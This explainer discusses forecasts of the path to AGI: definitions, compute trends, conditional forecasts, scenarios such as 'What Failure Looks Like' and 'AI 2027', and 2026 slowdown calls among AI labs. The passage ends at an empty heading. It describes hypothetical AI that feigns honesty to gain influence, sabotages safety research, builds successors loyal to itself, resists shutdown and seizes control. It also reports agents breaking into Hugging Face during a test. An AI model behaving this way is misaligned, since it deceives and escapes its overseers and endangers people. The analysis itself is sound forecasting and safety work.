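# Forecasts of the default path to AGI under present incentives and black-box scaling

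## What is a forecast of the default path to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. A forecast of the default path to AGI is a prediction of how and when such AI will probably arrive if companies and governments keep their present incentives and developers keep making AI more capable by training ever larger models whose inner workings nobody can read. The path is a "default" because nobody deliberately changes course. It still includes new algorithms, chips and products, since present incentives produce them.

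The default path might include a slump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, lists possible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in research: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. A plateau or a credit squeeze would be part of the default path because nobody has to decide on it, whereas a law limiting the size of models would be a departure from the path. People who compare forecast dates often miss this distinction.

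### What counts as AGI

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues collect eight. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which is close to the definition above. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors instead score AI against the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, which must change the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses "timelines" to mean the wait until AI has transformative effects on the world.

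One system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models already reach a kind of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports her reason, which is that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. Someone who requires AGI to have the full range of an adult's abilities can accept her claim about coding and still deny that these models qualify. Better tests wouldn't have settled a similar dispute in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

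Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The date also depends on whether a forecaster means when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when many people use it, or when its effects appear in productivity and employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

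Milestones that sound similar can also be far apart in time. Many forecasters now put dates on a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that evidence of AI speeding up AI research is relevant to that milestone but much less relevant to the later one of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Reaching the later milestone might depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research, which could be slow. The most careful writers therefore specify which milestone they are forecasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six end points that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

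### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next word (strictly, word fragment) in an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", an early version might assign "Paris" a probability of 20%. The training program measures the error, or loss, as minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 25%, the loss falls to 1.39. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

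In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developers set tasks whose results a program or a person can check, such as repairing faulty code until it passes its tests. The training program rewards any attempt that passes the check, regardless of how it passes. If the model makes sixteen attempts and three pass, the program adjusts the parameters so that the steps in those three become more likely and the steps in the other thirteen less likely.

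Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts these two stages among four drivers of recent progress. The other two are test-time compute (letting a finished model work longer on each problem) and agent scaffolding (the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps). In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working.

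The result is called a black box because its developers can't explain what the numbers in it do together, even though they have the whole file and can look up, copy or change any of them. In ordinary software, an engineer wrote each line for a reason and can usually say what the reason was. Nobody chose the parameters of a language model one by one. Each takes part in many different computations, and no key matches them to particular facts, skills or aims. Researchers can trace some behaviours to some parts of a model, but they can't tell from the file everything the model can do or what it will do in a new situation, so they have to run it to find out.

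Black-box scaling means making AI more capable by building larger models and training them with more computation and data, without first understanding how they work inside. Nobody can work out the abilities of next year's model from its design, so forecasters often plot the abilities of past models against the resources used to train them and extend the curve.

### Compute and effective compute

The main input is compute, the amount of computation a developer uses to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

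Raw compute understates progress because researchers also find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and its training compute grows fivefold a year, so that it uses 25 times as much in 2027. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given level of ability to a third each year, and so to a ninth over the two years. The 2027 model's effective compute is then 25 × 9 = 225 times the original, or 2.25 × 10²⁸ operations. It is as capable as a model trained with that many operations using 2025 algorithms.

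The threefold figure is only an illustration. The real figure is hard to measure because it depends on how ability is measured, and an algorithm that saves a lot of compute on coding may save little on other tasks. Effective compute is still central to default-path forecasts because its two factors can grow for different reasons. More chips require factories, power stations and money, while better algorithms require research. If AI takes over part of that research, effective compute can grow faster even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

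### What makes a forecast conditional

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked such questions of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting events. For example, if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, how likely is it that the rate of AI progress then more than triples? Someone might answer 60% while thinking AI is very unlikely to reach that level by 2027, so the 60% alone is not a reason to expect either event.

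Forecasts of the default path are also conditional, though people tend to leave out the "if" when they quote them. The condition varies between forecasters.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means supposing that transformative AI is built with methods like today's in a world much like today's, and asking what people should do about it. His nearcast features an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to believe they can build such AI within about a year. Magma can delay deploying a system for six to 24 months for safety without expecting a rival to deploy a similar one first, and its staff still understand little of what goes on inside their models. Much of this scenario comes from Ajeya Cotra, who made her own assumptions about racing, training methods and safety effort. Karnofsky wasn't predicting that transformative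 AI would arrive this soon. He assumed it because near arrivals are easier to picture concretely and leave the least time to react. If the world still looks like today's when transformative AI is a year away, the transition must be extremely abrupt, and he thought the real one would probably be somewhat less abrupt.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts dates, and since August 2026 it has stated that its forecasts hold if things go "as fast as is technically feasible". Before that, the group's documents implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of its members assumed none. Under the stated condition, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median dates for an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's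 January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Although they call these forecasts "all-things-considered", they allowed only for flaws in their own model and not for the chance of a government stepping in.

Read strictly, "as fast as is technically feasible" is also a little faster than the default path, since companies acting on present incentives lose some time to lawsuits, launch schedules and safety tests. The group's wording in November was looser. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for a pause in frontier development. These positions are consistent because the forecast describes what they expect without such a slowdown, which is why they want a pause.

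An all-things-considered forecast covers every way the future might go, including the ones in which companies agree to wait or governments make them. Mowshowitz gives one when he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He then gives a conditional forecast: assuming people do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

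An example with invented numbers shows how one forecaster can hold three dates for AGI at once. She runs a nearcast in which AGI arrives in 2027, to find out what her organisation should have ready by then. She gives that date only a 10% chance, even without a slowdown. Her median without a slowdown is 2030. She also sees a 40% chance that governments soon impose a slowdown, which would delay every date by five years. Her overall probability for each year is 0.6 times the figure without a slowdown plus 0.4 times the figure with one.

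| AGI by the end of | No slowdown | Slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 2032 | 65% | 10% | 43% |
| 2033 | 70% | 25% | 52% |

The overall figure passes 50% during 2033. So she plans for 2027, says 2030 when someone asks how fast the technology is moving, and would bet on 2033. If a treaty became more likely, only the 2033 date would change.

A forecast under a single condition can still give two dates, because the most likely year need not be the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year in *AI 2027*, but their medians were somewhat later. Such forecasts usually have a long late tail. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder puts 10% of the probability before June 2027, half before January 2030 and the last 10% after October 2070.

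Conditional forecasts are useful for making decisions because they can show what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows only that some event has a 20% chance of happening can tell little about whether a given policy would shift that chance. But conditional forecasts are harder to check. If a slowdown does come, nobody will learn whether the 2030 date was right, and a forecaster whose date slips can nearly always find some delay to blame. It would help if forecasters wrote down in advance how much delay, and of what kind, counts as a slowdown.

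### Where forecasters still disagree

Agreeing on a definition and a condition would settle some of the dispute about AGI, but a lot would remain. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and trace this to three questions.

One question is whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. This depends on whether larger models will keep improving at the rate past ones did, and whether that improvement leads to general intelligence. Models could keep improving without becoming generally intelligent. Scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's loss and the compute and data used to train it, have held over several orders of magnitude, and optimists see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks language models will fall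 short anyway because they have no model of the world and cannot plan. A stronger doubt is that present methods can't even produce an AI able to invent the missing method. This matters because, if that doubt is wrong, present methods might fall short of AGI but still produce an AI that finds a method that works. Sarma and colleagues would look for the answer in training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly in whether the resulting models can handle tasks unlike anything in their training.

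Forecasters also disagree about how fast capability will grow once AI gets near the human level. Some expect a gradual climb, in which AI speeds up research by increasing amounts, with visible effects at every stage. Others expect automated research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company before outsiders notice. A third group expects hardware, data or diminishing returns to limit the pace, whether people or AIs do the research. This period of growth is often called a takeoff, but forecasters define a "slow" takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if decades or centuries separate human-level AI from superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

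The remaining question is how quickly society would put AGI to use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Current adoption figures may not show which comparison fits AGI, because a sufficiently capable AI could help remove obstacles to its own use, which nobody has yet observed. If capability grows fast and adoption is slow, a few companies could hold systems far more capable than anything on the market while economic statistics barely change, and outsiders would have little evidence of what those systems could do until the companies released them.

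## What course of events do the main scenarios describe?

A scenario presents a forecast of the default path as a story in which each event helps cause the next. Four are especially well known, ranging from a short post with no dates to a month-by-month narrative with figures for computing power. Each depends heavily on one step, and a reader who rejects that step can reject most of what follows.

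### Losing control without a sudden takeover

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. He thought the common picture of one powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise was probably wrong.

The first scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test hundreds of messages and learn which ones make Bob vote for Alice. It can't learn in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap. Police forces drive down complaints, partly by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to repair, so they hand the repairs to AI that also pursues something easy to measure.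 People do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The scenario depends on people losing the ability to correct their measures, which wouldn't happen if AI became equally good at helping them judge what they can't easily measure.

In the second story, training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that sought influence for its own sake would score well, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Such systems stay useful until society relies so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many AI systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack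 then sets off a cascade of failures. If people are good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would have warned them. The story depends on training producing influence-seeking AI that nobody can filter out. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such AI, but he found it very plausible that this would happen by default.

Both stories in Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" assume that AI is in wide use before the disaster. Christiano added that with fast enough progress, the same problems would arise inside an AI company instead. AI 2027 is largely a story of that kind.

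### Writing the future one year at a time

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He objected that most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold forwards in time.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In its scenario, chatbots spread, models write out their reasoning before they answer, training runs cost $100 million, and the United States restricts exports of AI chips to China. Some of the dates were wrong. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote AI 2027, notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the export restrictions came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, as the essay had it. The scenario depends on companies finding it worthwhile to keep spending more on larger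 models, because without that spending governments would have little reason to fight over chips. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI and beyond, but he stopped at 2026.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from trend lines to argue that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He held that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

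Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases, so that he can add growth rates instead of multiplying them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the notice of a talk he gave, puts the trends at about half an OOM a year (a factor of about 3.2) from more compute and another half from better algorithms. Together they add up to one OOM a year, so effective compute grows tenfold in a year and 10,000-fold in four years.

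Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, and he compares the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expects similar growth after GPT-4 to produce another jump of that size by 2027. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Developers might give the model tools, a long-term memory or more time to think, turning a chatbot into an agent.

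This forecast is most open to doubt when it converts compute into ability. Orders of magnitude (OOMs) measure inputs, so counting them can't show that the next 10,000-fold increase will take models from the level of a high-school student to that of a researcher. School ages are also a loose way to describe a model. The inputs are uncertain too. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the essay's opening chapter, Aschenbrenner allows for three to six further OOMs by 2027, a thousandfold to millionfold increase, and he recognises that developers might run short of data.

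*Summary of Situational Awareness* describes a forecast in which automated researchers speed up AI research. The American and Chinese governments would "wake up" within a few years and devote enormous resources to winning the race to AGI. The American government would nationalise AGI research, both to stop theft and to prevent private companies from becoming the most powerful organisations in the world.

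### AI 2027: from coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In late 2025, OpenBrain is building data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The rest of the plot follows from the company's decision to concentrate on AI that is good at AI research. It makes this choice because the more of its own research it automates, the faster it can progress.

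The scenario tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the scenario assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional compute and continues at its old speed. A multiplier of *m* therefore makes overall AI progress about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast, as shown in the last column below.

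| Date in the story | Model | What it can do | Progress multiplier | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outdoes the best human coders | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the company's research | 10 | 5.5 |
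| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes every human AI researcher | 50 | 25.5 |

AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. In its scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government starts merging the country's AI research into one effort led by a company called DeepCent.

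In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company keeps the model secret and uses it for research. A small group of staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. In February China steals the model, copying the file in about 25 pieces in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

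Two breakthroughs in March lead to Agent-3. The first lets the model pass long lists of numbers to itself instead of written notes. Such a list might carry a thousand times as much information as a word fragment, which carries about 17 bits, but researchers can no longer follow the model's reasoning by reading it. AI 2027 concedes that its story would be "more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a great deal of compute to get the best possible answers out of a model, trains a new model to reach the same answers with less compute, and repeats.

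Agent-3 can do any coding task that OpenBrain's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal, because experiments need compute and someone has to choose which ones to run. OpenBrain therefore trains Agent-3 to choose experiments and to work in large teams. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller, cheaper version, but keeps the full model for internal use.

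By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If the company keeps racing, it has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027, nine months after coding is automated. The plot depends on this interval being short. AI 2027 says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. If the events of that year took five years, OpenBrain would find it much harder to keep its models secret, and governments would have time to do more than react.

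### The vote and the two endings

Agent-4 is misaligned. Training rewarded it mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it learned to treat its developers' rules as a nuisance. Researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been quietly sabotaging the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and the committee votes on whether to keep using the model.

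In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the president sees no reason to stop while America is winning. Officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice, and both countries let their AIs run weapons programmes and robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty, under which both sides install a successor, Consensus-1, that secretly serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

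In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them contradicting one another, and get enough evidence to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but it reasons in English that people can read. By reading its reasoning, researchers learn which training methods instil the intended aims, and they build an aligned successor. Meanwhile, the president transfers most of the other American companies' compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. As in the other ending, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design Consensus-1 to enforce it. The Chinese AI is still misaligned, but the American one is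 aligned, and humanity survives and becomes very rich. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether it ever gives up that power.

In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and the rivalry with China continues throughout. Humanity survives because a few months turn out to be enough to solve alignment. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the authors had tried to write a good ending that didn't need this much luck, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

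The authors recommend a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China rather than either ending, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so".

### How the authors arrived at 2027

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around mid-year. Romeo Dean worked on the compute and security forecasts, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending, and then threw the story away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They finished the race ending first. The slowdown ending was harder because they had to reach a good outcome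 from a bad starting position.

The scenario came with several quantitative supplements, including a model for predicting when coding would be automated, which critics later attacked. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast was made early and went more or less straight into the story, but that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained reasoning the authors had already done. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the story in 2027 because moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting.

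AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which the team saw as roughly the most likely single year, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. They first explained this in a footnote, then moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings".

### What the scenarios share and where they part

Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 describe much the same course of events up to the automation of AI research. A few American organisations lead, AI learns to do engineering work and then research, the most valuable models and methods stay secret, and fear of China makes stopping look dangerous. These developments reinforce one another. AI learns to code early partly because a computer can check whether code works, which makes coding easy to train on. Coding is also a large part of AI companies' work, so a company with a better coding model has good reason to keep it for its own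 research. Secrecy and a narrow lead then give rivals more reason to steal the model.

The earlier scenarios share less of this. The 2021 story ends before AI can automate research, although it already includes the struggle over chips. *What failure looks like* doesn't mention a leading company or China, and makes only the general point that states which slow down fall behind. Its disasters develop across an economy full of AI, so outsiders would see trouble for years. In AI 2027, the decisive events take place in one company over a few months, and the visible warning is a leaked memo.

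The two later scenarios differ most in how they treat the race. Aschenbrenner argues that America has to win it to preserve a liberal world order. In AI 2027, the race is the main reason people continue developing AI despite seeing evidence of misalignment.

AI 2027 also assumes that one company is clearly ahead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same organisation, AI Futures Project, questions that assumption, noting that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It retells the story with two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down.

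### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Every added detail makes a story less likely, because one more thing has to come true. People can miss this because details also make a story vivid, and vivid stories are easy to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The figures below are invented, and each chance assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance | Chance of the story so far |
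|---|---|---|
| A company automates coding by the end of 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 50% | 20% |
| Its aims are not the ones its developers intended | 60% | 12% |
| The company sees warning signs and carries on | 50% | 6% |
| The AI takes control | 70% | 4.2% |

No step looks far-fetched, but the chance that all of them happen is about 4%. If the scenario also requires China to steal a model (30%) and the AI to use biological weapons (20%), the chance falls to 0.25%.

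This is a good reason not to expect AI 2027 to come true as written, but a weaker reason to dismiss its conclusion. The AI could take control without any theft or biological weapon. If there is also a 25% chance at the fourth step that the company carries on because it never sees a warning sign, that route adds 2.1 percentage points and brings the chance of losing control to 6.3%, before counting any route that begins after 2027. Critics can also make any forecast look implausible by splitting it into enough steps, especially if they forget that the earlier steps make the later ones more likely.

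Christiano acknowledged in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Lifland later put only about 10% or 20% on the particular aims that he and his coauthors gave their AI. He also explained why always choosing the most likely event would have been a mistake. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story without any would be too uneventful.

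The main defence of these scenarios is that people can check a forecast that gives a month, a number of operations and a share of the world's chips, whereas almost any outcome fits a vague one. Writing in this much detail also helps forecasters notice where they have no idea how one event would lead to the next. Kokotajlo expected events to diverge quickly from his 2021 story. He asked anyone who later criticised him for this to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

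Accurate early chapters would be weaker evidence for the AI 2027 scenario than they seem. AI 2027 predicted the events that people could compare with reality by December 2026 mainly by extending trends. The steps its argument depends on, from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months, all fall in 2027.

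## Do present incentives keep developers racing?

Most forecasts of the default path assume that no leading developer will slow down alone, because a company that did so would give its lead to a rival. In the race ending of AI 2027, for example, the oversight committee keeps using a suspect model because a rival is two months behind. The assumption faced a serious test in the second half of 2026, when the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to slow down and two of those companies did so to some extent.

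### A race in which the fastest team wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the assumption. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

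A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, each knows both figures, and enmity is 1. If the leader plans for safety of 0.5, its score is 0.2. The rival can win by cutting its own safety to 0.29, for a score of 0.21. That would give it a 29% chance of success, which it prefers to the zero it gets if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, and the two keep responding to each other until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. At that point the leader scores 0.5, and the rival could only match it by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. So the leader wins, with an 80% risk of disaster. If its lead had been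 0.8 instead of 0.2, it could have kept its safety at 0.8, and the risk would have been 20%.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the rival has to accept safety of about *s* minus the lead, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* minus the lead is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which happens when *s* is at most the lead divided by *e*. In the example, halving enmity would let the leader double its safety to 0.4.

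In the model, the leader slows down even if no one else does, by as much as its lead allows, so the danger comes from narrow leads. People often wrongly cite the model as proof that nobody in a race can be careful.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

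| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both make every case worse. Adding teams does so mostly because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The average gap between them falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

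Teams are safest when they know neither their own position nor their rivals', because this knowledge gives them more reason to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. At moderate enmity, though, it is safer for every team to know every team's position than for each to know only its own.

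All these figures assume that dropping precautions can gain a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead, the risk for two fully informed teams with enmity of 1 falls from 67% to 23%, because corner-cutting seldom decides the winner. Adding teams can then even reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

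### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. All teams feel the same enmity, know capabilities either exactly or not at all, and go straight to equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. The model also leaves out the remedies they suggest, such as mergers, shared technology and agreements to hold back.

Two other omissions from the model matter more for 2026. The model leaves out small accidents, so the first disaster comes after one team has won, too late to scare anyone into changing course. It also leaves out any competitive benefit from precautions, which only slow a team down in the model, whereas a real company might gain customers or staff by being careful.

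Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has built his company's strategy on the second possibility, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have told them. If he is right, some precautions help a company more than they hold it back. This is more plausible for publishing a risk assessment than for leaving a data centre idle.

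The companies' written safety policies moved in the direction the model predicts, with two changes that made a company's caution depend on what its competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, to say that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind.

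### The calls to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, and said civilisation would find it very hard to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing everyone at once.

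The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to "pace" development so that society could prepare. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported his remarks. In a prisoner's dilemma between labs, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

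Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI's capabilities. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also said the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, and he feared that a more capable swarm could do the same across the whole internet within six to 12 months.

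He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
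2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea by August, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

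Critics pointed out that the advice benefited the person giving it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company loses least if every company slows to the same pace. That is a reason to distrust Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't explain why Altman, whose company was behind by Karpf's account, also agreed.

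### What the companies did in the next three months

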